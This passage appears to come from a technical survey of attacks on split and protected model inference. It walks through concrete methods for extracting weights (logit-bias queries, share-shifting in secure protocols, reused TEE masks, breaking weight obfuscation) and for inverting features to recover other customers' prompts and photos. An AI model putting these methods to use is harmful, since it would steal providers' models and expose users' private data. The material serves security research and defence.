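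Take a toy model with four tokens and a hidden width of two, whose output matrix W has the rows (1, 0), (0, 1), (1, 1) and (2, −1). A customer sends three prompts, which produce the hidden vectors (1, 2), (3, 1) and (2, −1) on the provider's server. The customer sees only the scores:

s₁ = (1, 2, 3, 0)

s₂ = (3, 1, 4, 5)

s₃ = (2, −1, 1, 5)

The third list equals the second minus the first. Every further prompt will also give some combination of s₁ and s₂, so the customer can conclude that the hidden width is two. The rank of a collection is the number of independent lists in it, which standard software can compute. For a model with a hidden width of 4,096, the rank rises with each new prompt until it reaches 4,096 and then stops.

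The same lists also reveal the layer itself. Writing s₁ and s₂ side by side as columns gives a matrix M with the rows (1, 3), (2, 1), (3, 4) and (0, 5). M equals WG, where G is the invertible 2 × 2 matrix whose columns are the first two hidden vectors. The customer knows M but not G, and more queries won't help, because a model with output matrix WG and hidden vectors G⁻¹h gives the same scores. If the server part is only this layer, the customer supplied the hidden vectors, so they know G and can compute W as MG⁻¹.

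Commercial services seldom return a score for every token. In *Stealing Part of a Production Language Model*, Carlini, Paleka and colleagues (2024) got around this by combining two features of OpenAI's interface. One returned log-probabilities for the few most likely tokens, and the other let customers add a bias to the score of any token they chose. With a large enough bias, a customer could push unlikely tokens into the top few, read their log-probabilities and subtract the bias. Including the same reference token in every request and subtracting its log-probability cancels the constant that turns scores into log-probabilities. If each answer shows five tokens, including the reference, collecting scores for 100,000 tokens takes about 25,000 requests.

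The attack in "Stealing Part of a Production Language Model" recovered the whole output matrix of two OpenAI models, Ada and Babbage, for less than $20, up to multiplication by an unknown matrix G. This confirmed that the models had hidden widths of 1,024 and 2,048, respectively. The attack also found the width of GPT-3.5 Turbo, and the paper estimates that recovering that model's output matrix would cost less than $2,000. The attack recovers only the last layer because the earlier layers are not linear.

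OpenAI and Google both changed their interfaces in response. OpenAI stopped the bias from affecting the log-probabilities it reports, so customers can no longer use it to reveal the log-probabilities of unlikely tokens. A split service that returned complete lists of scores would undo that protection and let a customer collect each list with one request. The customer's control over z would add little to the attack, since ordinary prompts already produce varied hidden vectors. The attack would reveal nothing new in a U-shaped language service, because its customers already hold the last layer.

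### Shifting a value without seeing it

Secure inference protocols try to hide all internal features from both sides. The customer gets a prediction without revealing their input, and the provider computes it without revealing the weights. *SEEK* (Chen and Fan, 2022) describes a common design. The provider's server runs the linear layers with homomorphic encryption, which allows arithmetic on encrypted numbers. For the steps between those layers, which replace negative numbers with zero, each side holds a random-looking share of every number.

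Suppose a layer produces y = −3. The server picks a random mask, r = 10, and sends y − r in encrypted form. The customer decrypts this to get −13, and the server keeps 10. Neither share alone reveals y, but they add up to it. The two sides then run a joint computation that replaces a negative total with zero and gives each a new share of the result.

This is safe if the customer follows the protocol. *Muse* (Lehmkuhl, Mishra and colleagues, 2021) showed how a malicious customer can exploit it. The customer adds 100 to their share, entering 87 instead of −13. This raises the total from −3 to 97, and because 97 is positive, the joint computation leaves it unchanged. The customer then subtracts 100 from their share of the result, so the next layer receives −3 instead of 0. The server can't detect this, because the share looks random either way.

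By doing this at every layer, the customer removes the step that makes deep networks hard to solve and turns the model into a chain of linear layers. As Chen and Fan explain, a large negative shift instead forces the output of a step to zero, after which the customer can add any numbers they like. They can therefore feed a chosen vector into any layer, as though the model had a cut point after each one. An ordinary split model gives its customers only one entry point, so the protocol exposes more to a cheating customer than an ordinary split model does, even though it was designed to hide more.

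The *Muse* attack needed 22 to 312 times fewer queries than the best earlier method that used only a model's answers. According to Srinivasan, Lehmkuhl and colleagues' slides for *Muse*, it recovers the weights exactly and works on networks 100 times deeper than the earlier method could handle. That earlier method solves for individual weights, and Chen and Fan put the most advanced method of this kind at about 200 queries per parameter. The *Muse* attack takes about 1/c queries per parameter, where c is the number of classes, because each answer contains c scores. A ten-class network with 11 million parameters, about the size of ResNet-18, would still take more than a million queries. An attacker who only wants a working copy may need fewer by training a surrogate.

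Returning only the top label does not prevent this kind of attack. Chen and Fan find a point where two classes tie by repeatedly halving the distance between inputs with different labels, then shift one hidden value. If that value is negative, a small upward shift changes nothing, because the next step outputs zero for any negative value. Once the shift is large enough to make the value positive, the tie usually breaks, and the size of the shift reveals the hidden value. If the value is positive, they subtract an amount before that step and add it back afterward, which changes nothing until the subtraction takes the value below zero. Once they know the values on both sides of a linear layer, they can solve for its weights.

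On ResNet-18, recovering hidden weights took just under 50 queries per parameter, with an average error below 0.03 percent. Recovering the whole model at that rate would take roughly half a billion queries, each a slow cryptographic exchange. The result is more worrying for providers whose models are small or whose customers already have most of the weights.

Muse, the repair by Lehmkuhl and colleagues, attaches an authentication code to each share the customer receives. The code depends on a key that only the server knows, so a customer who changes the share can't produce a matching code. Before each joint computation, the customer gets the data needed to take part only if their share passes this check.

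While a customer waits for an answer, Muse is 1.7 to 2.2 times slower than an equivalent protocol that assumes the customer can be trusted, and sends 1.4 times as much data. Most of the extra work happens in advance, and the slides report a 20-fold increase in communication at that stage. In *CRISP*, Fang, Zheng and Gu (2026) put Muse's total computation and communication at about 15 times that of Delphi, the protocol Muse builds on.

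SIMC, a later design by Chandran, Gupta and colleagues, cut Muse's communication by a factor of more than 28, according to Fang and colleagues, whose own protocol, CRISP, reduces it by up to another 94 percent. Fang and colleagues also found that SIMC can leak the inputs and outputs of its hidden steps if an engineer combines it with certain techniques for reusing encrypted circuits. A customer could then recover the weights by ordinary linear regression. The flaw appears only in that combination, but engineers have a reason to try it because these protocols are so resource-intensive.

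### Masks from a fixed set

Some designers use special hardware to avoid the overhead of cryptography. The provider ships the model to the customer's device and keeps the secrets needed to run it in a trusted execution environment (TEE), an isolated part of the processor that even the device's owner should not be able to read. The TEE takes over the role of the provider's server. Many TEEs are too slow or have too little memory to run a large language model, so they pass the big matrix multiplications to the device's graphics card, which the customer controls.

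Saini, Jiang and Liu (2026), in *Vulnerabilities in Partial TEE-Shielded LLM Inference with Precomputed Noise*, describe how this works. The TEE adds a random mask m to the features a and sends the sum to the graphics card, which multiplies it by the weights W. The TEE then subtracts the mask's contribution:

(a + m)W − mW = aW

In TransLinkGuard, one such system, the provider also shuffles the weights into a secret order. The graphics card can compute with the shuffled weights, but only the TEE has the order needed to arrange the features to match. A customer who learns the order can recover the original weights.

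A fresh mask m for every request would hide the order, but computing mW takes as much work as computing aW, so the TEE would gain nothing from using the graphics card. The shortcut is to prepare a few masks n₁ to n_K in advance and store them with their products n₁W to n_KW. For each request, the TEE combines the stored masks using random coefficients to form m, then combines the stored products using the same coefficients to get mW. With ten stored masks, the memory needed for one layer of LLaMA-3 8B, a fairly small language model, falls from about 224 megabytes to 0.7, and the delay falls from 70 milliseconds to 0.23.

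The mixtures look random, but they all lie in the same K-dimensional subspace. Suppose there is only one stored mask and features have three numbers. The customer controls the graphics card, which passes features to the TEE, so they can replace the real features with zeros. The TEE then returns only a mask, say (2, 4, 6), and the customer learns that every mask is a multiple of (1, 2, 3). Next they enter (1, 0, 0) and receive (5, 10, 16). Subtracting 1 from the third number gives (5, 10, 15), which is a multiple of (1, 2, 3), while subtracting 1 from either of the others doesn't give a multiple. The secret order therefore moves the first position to the third.

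The full attack does the same with more dimensions. The customer enters zeros slightly more than K times and uses the results to build a filter that removes anything in the masks' subspace. They then enter one vector for each position and see where it ends up. If they don't know K, they can find it from the rank of the collected masks, which stops rising at K just as the rank of token scores stops rising at the hidden width.

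For one layer of LLaMA-3 8B, the attack used 14,346 queries and took about 6.2 minutes. At that speed, recovering the secret orders for all 32 layers would take a few hours. For a model with 405 billion parameters, one layer took about 101 minutes. The rebuilt 8B model scored 82.34 percent on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, the same as the original. It also ran at 240 tokens per second instead of 18, because it no longer needed the TEE.

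Saini and colleagues attacked their own simulation of TransLinkGuard, not a deployed product. They also assumed that the system reuses stored masks, which they argue it would need to do for large models. Their measurements support this, since a user with a 128-token prompt waited 187 seconds for the first token with fresh masks and 3.61 seconds with stored ones. Storing more masks only delays the attack, and a TEE with 128 megabytes of memory has room for at most about 56 per layer. Mixing a random subset of the masks each time doesn't help either, because the results stay in the same subspace.

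The same weakness affects checks that the graphics card is computing correctly. Soter, another TEE system, mixes test vectors with known answers into the real features. It builds these tests from ten stored vectors. Saini and colleagues recovered the subspace that contains the tests. A customer who does this can answer every test correctly and change all the other results.

### Locked weights and their public ancestors

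Another approach masks the weights instead of the features. Its designers usually assume that the provider fine-tuned a public model on private data and shipped the result to customers. Fine-tuning changes the weights only slightly, so each column of a private weight matrix points in almost the same direction as a column of the public matrix. Wang and colleagues showed in 2025 that several popular schemes shuffle and rescale the columns but don't change their directions, so a customer can match each masked column to its public counterpart.

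Their replacement, ArrowCloak, changes the directions too. It turns each private column wᵢ into

pᵢwᵢ + qᵢv

and then shuffles the results. The numbers pᵢ and qᵢ differ from column to column, but v is the same for the whole matrix. That keeps the scheme fast, because the TEE has to work out the effect of only one mask direction.

Liu, Ouyang and colleagues (2026), in *Hiding Directions, Leaking Structure*, used the shared v to break the scheme. The columns contain different amounts of v, so they vary most in that direction. A standard matrix decomposition found v to within 0.032 degrees in every layer measured. Their attack, ArrowRevelio, removes v from both the public and the locked columns, matches what is left, and then estimates pᵢ and the amount of v in each column to recover wᵢ.

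ArrowRevelio sends no queries to the model, so limiting or monitoring queries cannot stop it. It took 11.5 seconds on BERT-base, a small, older language model. Across six combinations of model and task, it matched at least 99.92 percent of the columns correctly. The three rebuilt classifiers had a fidelity of 94.39 to 99.54 percent.

Wang and colleagues had argued that breaking ArrowCloak would require solving Learning with Errors, a problem that cryptographers believe to be hard. They rewrote the task of breaking ArrowCloak to look like Learning with Errors. Liu, Ouyang and colleagues point out that this is the wrong direction, because a proof would have to show that anyone who can break ArrowCloak can also solve Learning with Errors.

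An obvious fix is to use several shared directions instead of one. The table shows how well this protected a BERT-base model that labels film reviews as positive or negative. The last column compares the amount of arithmetic the TEE does with the amount it would do if it ran all the protected multiplications itself.

| Shared mask directions | Columns matched (%) | Fidelity of the copy (%) | TEE arithmetic (% of running everything inside) |
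|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100.00 | 99.54 | 0.2 |
| 64 | 100.00 | 95.53 | 12.5 |
| 128 | 100.00 | 90.02 | 25 |
| 256 | 100.00 | 74.43 | 50 |
| 512 | 99.98 | 48.05 | 100 |

With only two possible answers, a fidelity of 48 percent is no better than guessing. But by that point, the TEE does as much arithmetic as it would without the graphics card, so the mask no longer saves any work.

Zhou, Li and colleagues argue in *Understanding the Security Boundary of Obfuscation-based On-Device LLM Protection* (2026) that the problem extends well beyond ArrowCloak. They show that many published schemes combine the same four operations: shuffling columns, rescaling them, changing a few scattered entries and adding a mask with a small number of shared directions. Their attack, Collapse, targets any combination of these operations. It extracted accurate copies of models protected by ArrowCloak and two other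 recent schemes, TSQP and LoRO.

Collapse also exploits the way many systems change their secret keys every few rounds to stop a customer from collecting many observations under one key. Each change gives the customer another masked version of the same weights, and Collapse compares these versions to separate the weights from the masks. It then corrects the remaining errors by training on a small set of labelled examples, typically less than 1 percent of the original training data.

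Zhou and colleagues propose two further operations that mix rows and columns more thoroughly. These reduced the average accuracy of the copies to about what an attacker could achieve from the model's answers alone. However, ArrowCloak looked equally strong against the attack it was built to stop. Zhou and colleagues tested the new scheme only against the existing version of Collapse, and they do not claim that it would withstand an attack designed for it.

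ArrowRevelio and Collapse both require the attacker to know which public model the private one came from. A provider that trained its model from scratch and never released it would be safe from them, though not from the attack on reused feature masks, which needs no public model. *SoK* (Huang, Zheng and colleagues, 2026), a survey of AI on mobile devices, finds that many attacks in this area depend on strong assumptions about how developers deploy a model, but also that the defences are incomplete and costly. Assuming that the attacker knows the public model seems realistic for many smaller companies, which often adapt an open model because they can't afford to train their own.

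Providers can also protect only part of a model. Sun, Jiang and colleagues (2025), in *TensorShield*, identify the blocks of weights that a thief would most need and protect only those. They report almost the same security as running the whole model in a TEE, at up to 25 times the speed of earlier systems. But some of the protected blocks still go to the graphics card in disguised form, so the security depends partly on how hard the disguise is to undo.

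*PrivDNN* (Ren, Liu and colleagues, 2026) instead encrypts the most important neurons and lets the customer run the whole model. The customer multiplies each encrypted result by a random number and sends it to the provider, which decrypts it and sends it back. The design assumes that customers follow the protocol. A customer who didn't could apparently multiply the encrypted weights by random numbers too and have the provider decrypt them, unless the provider could distinguish them from results.

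Newer hardware can run an entire model inside a TEE, including on the graphics card, which removes the need for masks. Liu, Ouyang and colleagues note that mature support is still largely limited to recent NVIDIA server cards, which few customers own. A provider that owns such servers can keep f₂ on them, so customers have to query it and never receive a locked copy to study offline.

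## Reconstructing another customer's input from their features

When every customer receives the same f₁, a malicious customer can use it to reconstruct other customers' inputs. In this attack, called feature inversion, the attacker first learns to invert f₁ using only their own account and inputs, then applies the inverse to z*, the features of another customer's photograph or prompt.

The first step is cheap and leaves almost no trace. The second is harder, because the attacker doesn't normally receive z*.

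### Learning to reverse the client part

He, Zhang and Lee (2019), in *Model Inversion Attacks Against Collaborative Inference*, describe two methods. One trains an inverse network, g, which takes in features and returns an input:

1. The attacker gathers inputs x₁ to x_m of the kind that the service handles, runs each through f₁ and keeps the features zᵢ = f₁(xᵢ).
2. They train g to minimize the average squared error, (1/m) × Σ ‖g(zᵢ) − xᵢ‖².
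3. When they get hold of z*, they compute g(z*).

The attacker doesn't need to know the weights of f₁ or even its architecture. He et al. gave g an entirely different design from f₁. Sealing f₁ inside a program or chip therefore doesn't prevent the attack if the attacker can read the features it outputs.

The provider can't see the first two steps either, because the customer can run a million photographs through f₁ without sending anything to the server. The query limits and account bans that slow down model extraction have no effect here.

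The other method needs the weights of f₁ but no training images. The attacker starts with a plain gray picture x and repeatedly adjusts its pixels to reduce

‖f₁(x) − z*‖² + λ TV(x)

The first term measures how far the picture's features are from the victim's. TV(x), the total variation, adds up the differences between neighboring pixels, so it penalizes speckled pictures and favors smooth areas with clear edges. λ sets the balance between the two terms. After many layers, very different pictures can produce similar features, so the attacker has to rely more on the second term.

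He et al. made 500 adjustments for cuts near the input and 5,000 for deeper ones. The attacker must repeat this for every picture, whereas a trained inverse network needs only a single pass. With either method, the attacker can check a reconstruction by running it through f₁ and comparing the result with z*. A poor match means the reconstruction is wrong, but a good match doesn't guarantee it is right.

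### Early results on small images

He and colleagues tested both methods on the LeNet-5 network with MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits. They split the network after its first convolutional layer, which scans the image with small filters, and then after its second. The split after the second layer left only a pooling step and the three fully connected layers on the server.

They scored the reconstructions in two ways. The peak signal-to-noise ratio (PSNR) compares pixels:

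PSNR = 10 × log₁₀(255² ÷ mean squared pixel error)

For pixel values from 0 to 255, a PSNR of 40 decibels (dB) corresponds to a typical error of about 2.5 levels, 20 dB to about 25 and 10 dB to about 81. The structural similarity index (SSIM) matches human perception more closely than PSNR does. It compares brightness, contrast and structure, and reaches 1 for identical images.

| Method | Attacker's images | First cut: PSNR (dB) / SSIM | Second cut: PSNR (dB) / SSIM |
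|---|---|---|---|
| White-box optimization | None | 39.69 / 0.997 | 15.10 / 0.600 |
| Inverse network | The model's training images | 39.64 / 0.989 | 20.35 / 0.733 |
| Inverse network | Other images of digits | 40.72 / 0.995 | 20.81 / 0.805 |
| Inverse network | Random noise | 14.76 / 0.719 | 7.72 / 0.431 |

The reconstructions were almost perfect at the first cut and blurrier but still readable at the second, where the inverse network did better than white-box optimization. The inverse network worked as well when trained on other images of digits as on the model's own training images, so an attacker only needs images of the same kind. Random noise was a poor substitute on MNIST, but for a cut after the first layer of a CIFAR-10 classifier, an inverse network trained on noise still reached 48.59 dB.

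Reconstructions were worse when the model was split at a deeper layer. When the CIFAR-10 classifier was split after all six convolutional layers, an inverse network trained on similar images produced reconstructions with a PSNR of 13.95 dB and an SSIM of 0.22. In a later version of the work, He and colleagues count a reconstruction as recognizable if its PSNR is above 10 dB or its SSIM is above 0.3. The CIFAR-10 reconstructions would meet the PSNR threshold, but white-box reconstructions with nearly the same PSNR were hardly recognizable to the eye, so PSNR alone is a poor guide to how much a reconstruction reveals.

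In all of these experiments, the attacker was the cloud server, which received the features as part of its normal work. Its difficulty was learning to invert an f₁ that ran on someone else's device. He et al. designed an attack for a server that could neither read nor query f₁, in which the server uses its own f₂ to train a replacement for it. A customer trying to reconstruct another customer's input would mainly have difficulty getting that customer's features.

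*Privacy-Preserving Security Inference Towards Cloud-Edge Collaborative Using Differential Privacy* (Wang, Chen and Wang, 2022) studies an attacker much closer to a malicious customer. This "malicious edge node" sends the service legitimate requests and starts with no knowledge of the model or its weights. It can also record the features that other devices upload. It uses its own requests to train an inverse network against VGG-16, a larger relative of VGG-11, and then applies that network to the recorded features.

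On CIFAR-10, the reconstructions were recognizable but worse than those a curious cloud provider obtained by white-box optimization. In earlier work, He and colleagues generally found that the inverse network did as well or better when the attacker had similar images. Wang and colleagues attribute their result to the attacker's lack of prior knowledge, which makes the inverse network depend heavily on its training pairs. A customer who can read the weights of f₁ can run both methods and keep the reconstruction whose features are closer to z*.

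### Getting hold of the victim's features

Wang and colleagues assume that the malicious node can record other devices' features, but they don't demonstrate how. Obtaining those features is the main obstacle for a real attacker. A customer can build an excellent inverse of f₁ by probing it for months, but probing never produces another customer's z*.

The simplest way to obtain another customer's features is to record them from an unencrypted network link. The test device in the experiments by Wang and colleagues sent its features over Wi-Fi, which anyone within range can record. Standard encryption, such as the TLS protocol that protects ordinary websites, makes the recording useless, and a commercial service reached over the internet would normally use it. Unencrypted links are more plausible on private networks, such as in a factory whose cameras send features to a server in the same building.

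Encryption doesn't hide how much data is sent. *LLM-Attack Suite* (Politis and Pappas, 2026), a framework for testing the privacy of split language models, lists packet sizes and timing as a separate source of leaks. If each token is sent as 4,096 two-byte numbers, it adds 8,192 bytes to the message. An eavesdropper could divide the size of an encrypted message by that figure to estimate the length of the prompt, but not its content.

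Encryption doesn't help when the attacker's machine is one of the intended recipients. In a network like Petals, each participant has to read the incoming features. In *Prompt Inversion Attack against Collaborative Inference of Large Language Models*, Qu, Zhou and colleagues (2025) study a participant who does this work correctly but keeps a copy of everything that arrives and later reconstructs the prompts offline. They note that prompts often contain names and contact details, and that people trade well-written prompts on online markets.

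A customer could take this position by lending a graphics card to the pool. They would see only the requests that pass through their blocks, but nobody would have reason to suspect them, because their card would return correct results. A provider with secret weights wouldn't hand blocks of its model to strangers, so this is mainly a risk for pools that run public models.

Features can also leak after the provider has received them. Politis and Pappas list logs, traffic captures, crash dumps, checkpoints and backups among the places where an attacker might find stored data. A provider that carefully guards its customers' prompts may be less careful with a log of unlabeled numbers. An attacker who keeps a copy of the matching version of f₁ can still invert the features in a leaked log after the provider changes f₁ in a later release.

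A customer who breaks into the server could read features directly from its memory. The vLLM flaw that potentially let users run their own code would have given them a way to break in. Features may also remain in a graphics card's memory after a request ends. This risk depends on how the provider separates customers on shared hardware.

Finally, a customer could cooperate with the server's operator. *A Federated Splitting Framework for LLMs* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) considers this attack in its design for FL-LLaMA, also known as FedSEA-LLaMA, in which several clients fine-tune one language model in a U-shaped arrangement. A malicious client gives its private text to the server, which already receives that client's features. The server uses these matching pairs to train a decoder, the text equivalent of an inverse network, and then applies it to an honest client's features. Both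 clients continue to receive correct results, so the honest one has no sign of the attack.

This cooperation would be pointless if the server's operator had created f₁, because the operator could produce as many pairs as it wanted. It makes more sense when a cloud company hosts f₂ for another firm and never receives f₁, or when clients have trained their own first layers. In the first case, a single dishonest customer could give the cloud company a copy of f₁ to use with the features it receives from every other customer.

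### Photographs

Reconstructing large photographs from their features is now practical with a modest amount of data. *What Your Features Reveal* (Ren, He and colleagues, 2025) introduces FIA-Flow, which uses parts of the public image generator Stable Diffusion. The generator represents each picture as a compressed code, and FIA-Flow first learns to translate features into such a code. Decoding this code directly usually produces a blurry picture, because it doesn't quite resemble the codes of natural images. A second network therefore corrects the code before the generator's decoder turns it into a photograph.

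The attacker doesn't need to know the architecture or weights of f₁. They train FIA-Flow once on images paired with their features, and it then reconstructs each new image from its features in one pass. Ren and colleagues trained it on at most 4,096 pairs, less than 0.32 percent of ImageNet's training images, and tested it on 1,000 other ImageNet images.

The table shows the results for ResNet-50, a 50-layer image classifier whose blocks form four stages. The researchers split it after the third block of each stage. They used a ResNet-50 classifier to label every reconstruction. They also had a vision-language model describe the original and the reconstruction to check whether both showed the same main object.

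| Cut in stage | PSNR (dB) | Correct label (%) | Same main object (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 30.01 | 71.3 | 70.1 |
| 2 | 29.65 | 71.0 | 69.8 |
| 3 | 26.29 | 69.8 | 63.4 |
| 4 | 20.31 | 36.8 | 18.0 |

Reconstructions hardly deteriorated until the last cut, which comes after the network's final block and leaves the server almost nothing to do. Even there, an attacker with only 128 pairs produced pictures that the classifier labeled correctly 27.7 percent of the time. The classifier was the same type as the model under attack, which may have inflated its scores. The comparison of main objects is more independent and shows a much steeper fall at the last cut.

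FIA-Flow worked on more than one kind of network. The classifier correctly labeled 70.6 percent of the reconstructions from a fairly early cut in Swin-B, which uses the attention mechanism common in language models, and 42.8 percent of those from the last block of DINOv2, a general-purpose image encoder. FIA-Flow also worked on COCO, a collection of everyday scenes, although Ren and colleagues had trained it only on ImageNet. An object detector's results on the COCO reconstructions and on the originals agreed at a rate of 69.0 percent under the looser of two standards.

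The sharper pictures may not be accurate in every detail. At the deepest ResNet-50 cut, applying the correction in ten small steps instead of one raised the share of pictures with the right main object from 18.0 to 38.3 percent, but lowered the PSNR from 20.31 to 19.21 dB. The generator was apparently filling in plausible detail that the features no longer contained. An attacker might therefore learn that a photograph shows a woman at a desk but reconstruct the wrong face.

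Ren and colleagues name two possible attackers: someone who intercepts features in transit and a curious cloud server. A customer could do all the training with their own copy of f₁ and a few thousand public photographs. They would need access to a powerful graphics card, since the researchers trained on NVIDIA A100s, and would still have to intercept or steal the victim's features.

### Prompts

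Text is easier to recover exactly because every token in a prompt comes from a fixed vocabulary. The attacker only has to estimate each token's embedding closely enough that the right token is the nearest one. The table compares recent results.

| Study | Model and cut | Attacker in the study | Text recovered | Could a customer do this? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qu and colleagues | Llama-65B, after 60 of 80 blocks | A participant who relays features | 88.4% of tokens | Yes, by lending a graphics card to the pool |
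| Fan and Wang | Ten Qwen3 and Falcon3 models, after 5 blocks | The server | 92 to 100% of tokens | Yes, if they obtain the features |
| Politis and Pappas | GPT-2, after 6 of 12 blocks | An eavesdropper, a relay or a server operator | 94.2% of tokens | Yes, with access to the link or a relay |
| Zhang and colleagues | LLaMA2-7B, after 1 to 3 blocks | The server, helped by a client | Almost nothing | Yes, as the client who helps |

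In these models, the features at each position depend only on the tokens up to that position. An attacker can therefore recover a prompt from left to right. They run f₁ on every possible first token and keep the one whose features match the first row of z*. They then fix that token and look for the second. At position j, they choose the token t that minimizes

‖f₁(x̂₁, …, x̂ⱼ₋₁, t)ⱼ − z*ⱼ‖²

where x̂₁ to x̂ⱼ₋₁ are the tokens found so far. A 100-token prompt from a vocabulary of 32,000 takes at most 3.2 million runs of f₁, a tiny number compared with the 32,000¹⁰⁰ possible prompts. Qu and colleagues argue that this search recovers the prompt perfectly. Fan and Wang cite a proof that supports them, which found that different prompts almost always produce different features.

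The attacker must be able to run f₁ but doesn't need to read its weights, so sealing f₁ would only slow the search down. If one run took five milliseconds, 3.2 million runs would take about four and a half hours on the customer's device. An attacker could shorten the search by training a small network on their own prompts to suggest likely tokens.

When f₁ contains dozens of blocks, trying every token in the vocabulary takes too long. Qu and colleagues shorten the search by first treating the embeddings as ordinary numbers and adjusting them until the resulting features match z*, with a penalty for straying far from the embeddings of real tokens. For each position, they then test only the ten tokens nearest to the result and ten more that are likely according to a smaller language model. A 100-token prompt therefore takes about 2,000 tests.

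The attack recovered 88.4 percent of tokens from the features produced by Llama-65B's first 60 blocks, compared with 22.8 percent for the best earlier method. Without the penalty and the final tests, it recovered 38.5 percent. Recovery fell only slightly with depth, from 93.2 percent with features taken after 16 blocks to 87.5 percent after 64. These figures come from 150 airline reviews. On medical and legal texts, the attack recovered more than 90 percent of tokens.

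The remaining errors matter because names and numbers are often what an attacker wants. After 60 blocks, the attack recovered only 66 percent of names and other key terms without a mistake. In one example, it reproduced most of a long review word for word but garbled the opening sentence, which contained the flight number and date. It changed the flight number from JP650 to "pp250".

Keeping fine-tuning secret gave little protection. Many users adapt a public model by adding small trained components called LoRA adapters and leaving the original weights unchanged. Qu and colleagues assumed that the attacker knew the original weights but not the adapters in the earlier blocks. They estimated the adapters and the prompt in turn, and recovered 85.4 to 90.5 percent of tokens from three such models. They ran all of these attacks in simulation rather than on a live network. Before publishing, they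 warned the developers of Petals and of LocalAI, another project that supports shared inference.

Fan and Wang found that a simpler attack works as well on newer models split closer to the input. It adjusts the embeddings of the whole prompt at once and, at the end, replaces each with the nearest embedding of a real token. Against most of the Qwen3 and Falcon3 models, more than 98 percent of the tokens in the reconstructions were correct. The prompts included patients' questions to doctors, with an average length of about 112 tokens.

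In a comparison on Qwen3-8B, their attack scored 99.5 percent on the average of two measures, the share of reconstructed tokens that were correct and the share of original tokens that were recovered. The attack by Qu and colleagues scored 98.5 percent. An older method, which trains a network to predict each token from its features, scored 43.1 percent but took 13 seconds per prompt instead of 7 minutes. A customer with many stolen features might use the fast method to find interesting prompts and the slow one to read them.

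The attacker in these experiments was the server, which had access to the complete model, but the attack used only f₁, the embedding matrix and the victim's features. A customer of an ordinary two-part service already has f₁ and the embedding matrix, and could run the same attack if they obtained the victim's features from a leaked log.

An attacker can recover most tokens but still reconstruct few passages without errors. Politis and Pappas attacked GPT-2, a small language model from 2019, with passages of 32 tokens. Their attacker used 32 public documents to learn a linear map from features to embeddings, listed 32 candidates for each position and kept the two best partial reconstructions at every step. It recovered 94.2 percent of tokens but only 13.7 percent of passages without a mistake. If errors were independent, the share of perfect passages would be similar, at about 15 percent (0.942³²).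 Perfect reconstruction would be rarer for longer prompts, but a reader could usually still follow the text.

By default, the attacker in that study had the public version of GPT-2's first layers, while the victim's copy had changed slightly through fine-tuning. With the victim's exact layers, the attacker recovered 20.2 percent of passages perfectly. When the model was cut at the third block, having the exact layers raised the share from 43.1 to 51.4 percent. Politis and Pappas treat the exact copy as an extra advantage that would require a leak, but in a shared service every customer has it from the start. If the service trains across the cut, an observer who also sees the returned gradients can recover more of the text.

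The share of text that can be recovered also depends on the type of text. Politis and Pappas, using only the linear map, recovered 63 percent of tokens from Wikipedia passages and 65 percent from computer code. They recovered every token from artificial clinical notes, which followed fixed templates. Real clinical notes vary more, but standard forms and contracts may be similarly easy to reconstruct.

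The near-zero result from Zhang and colleagues seems to contradict all of this. Their colluding server trained a decoder on one client's text and used it to try to reconstruct another's. With just one block on the client's side, the reconstructions scored 0.003 on BLEU-4, a measure of overlapping word sequences, even without protective noise. They conclude that keeping at least one block on the client effectively prevents inversion.

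The evidence for that conclusion is weak. The attack failed without any added protection, so it may have failed more because the decoder was poor than because the features were safe. Politis and Pappas warn that a defence can look effective when the attack would have failed anyway. Zhang and colleagues also assumed that the server didn't know the client's weights, although anyone can obtain the original weights of LLaMA2. An attacker who started from those would only have to estimate how fine-tuning changed them, much as Qu and colleagues did through 60 blocks.

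## Where to cut the model, and what altering the features costs

A provider that wants to prevent copying should keep as many layers as possible on its server. With image models, its honest customers benefit from having more layers on their own devices, because each extra layer makes their features harder to turn back into a photograph. The provider can move the cut point, alter the features, or give each customer a different client part.

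### The conflict over depth

Li and colleagues measured both risks on VGG-11 and CIFAR-10. They tested copying with Train-ME, which trains new server layers on 1,000 of the provider's images. They tested privacy by training an inverse network on 10,000 CIFAR-10 images and recording the mean squared error (MSE) of its reconstructions, where a higher MSE means better privacy. Moving a fifth layer to the server lowered the copy's accuracy only slightly, from 91.02 to 90.23 percent, but nearly halved the MSE, from 0.0217 to 0.0114.

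The provider has to keep far more layers on the server before copying becomes difficult. Targeted attacks designed on a copy of six server layers still fooled the original model 99.5 percent of the time. With eight server layers, the rate fell to 34.2 percent, but that left only three layers on the device. Li and colleagues note that earlier defences against inversion did not work well on VGG-11 when the device had fewer than three layers.

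He and colleagues recommend keeping at least one fully connected layer on the device, because their reconstructions became much worse at the first such layer. A convolutional layer combines only neighboring values, while a fully connected layer combines all of them and usually outputs fewer numbers than it receives. A provider with a valuable model could hardly follow this advice. VGG-11 normally ends in three fully connected layers, so moving one to the device would leave two on the server, and all five extraction attacks matched the original model at that depth. He and colleagues also tested this cut against their weakest attacker, who could neither read nor query f₁, whereas a malicious customer can usually do both.

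Newer inversion attacks weaken the case for handing layers to customers. FIA-Flow's reconstructions from ResNet-50 barely got worse until the last stage, so a provider could hand over most of such a model and add little to its customers' privacy.

Li and colleagues tested only image models, but the conflict should be much milder for large language models. Judging by Qu and colleagues' results for Llama-65B, moving the cut from block 16 to block 60 would give away more than half of the model and reduce token recovery by only about five points. A language-model provider therefore has little reason to cut deep. It can cut early, which also suits devices with little memory, and protect prompts by other means.

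### Penalizing the client part's weights

L1 regularization is the only defence here that researchers tested against both copying and inversion. During training, the provider adds a penalty for the size of the client part's weights:

L = L_task + λ Σ |wᵢ|

The sum covers the weights in f₁, and λ sets the strength of the penalty. The penalty pushes many weights toward zero, which limits what f₁ can extract from an image. This gives a thief a less useful starting point, and the features may also reveal less about the input. Li and colleagues tested three values of λ.

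| Server layers | λ | Original's accuracy (%) | Copy's accuracy (%) | Reconstruction error (MSE) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0 | 91.45 | 91.02 | 0.0217 |
| 4 | 0.00005 | 90.66 | 89.44 | 0.0274 |
| 4 | 0.0001 | 87.90 | 86.24 | 0.0280 |
| 4 | 0.0002 | 82.96 | 80.56 | 0.0262 |
| 5 | 0 | 91.71 | 90.23 | 0.0114 |
| 5 | 0.00005 | 90.43 | 87.45 | 0.0270 |
| 5 | 0.0001 | 88.37 | 82.18 | 0.0239 |
| 5 | 0.0002 | 85.00 | 76.45 | 0.0145 |

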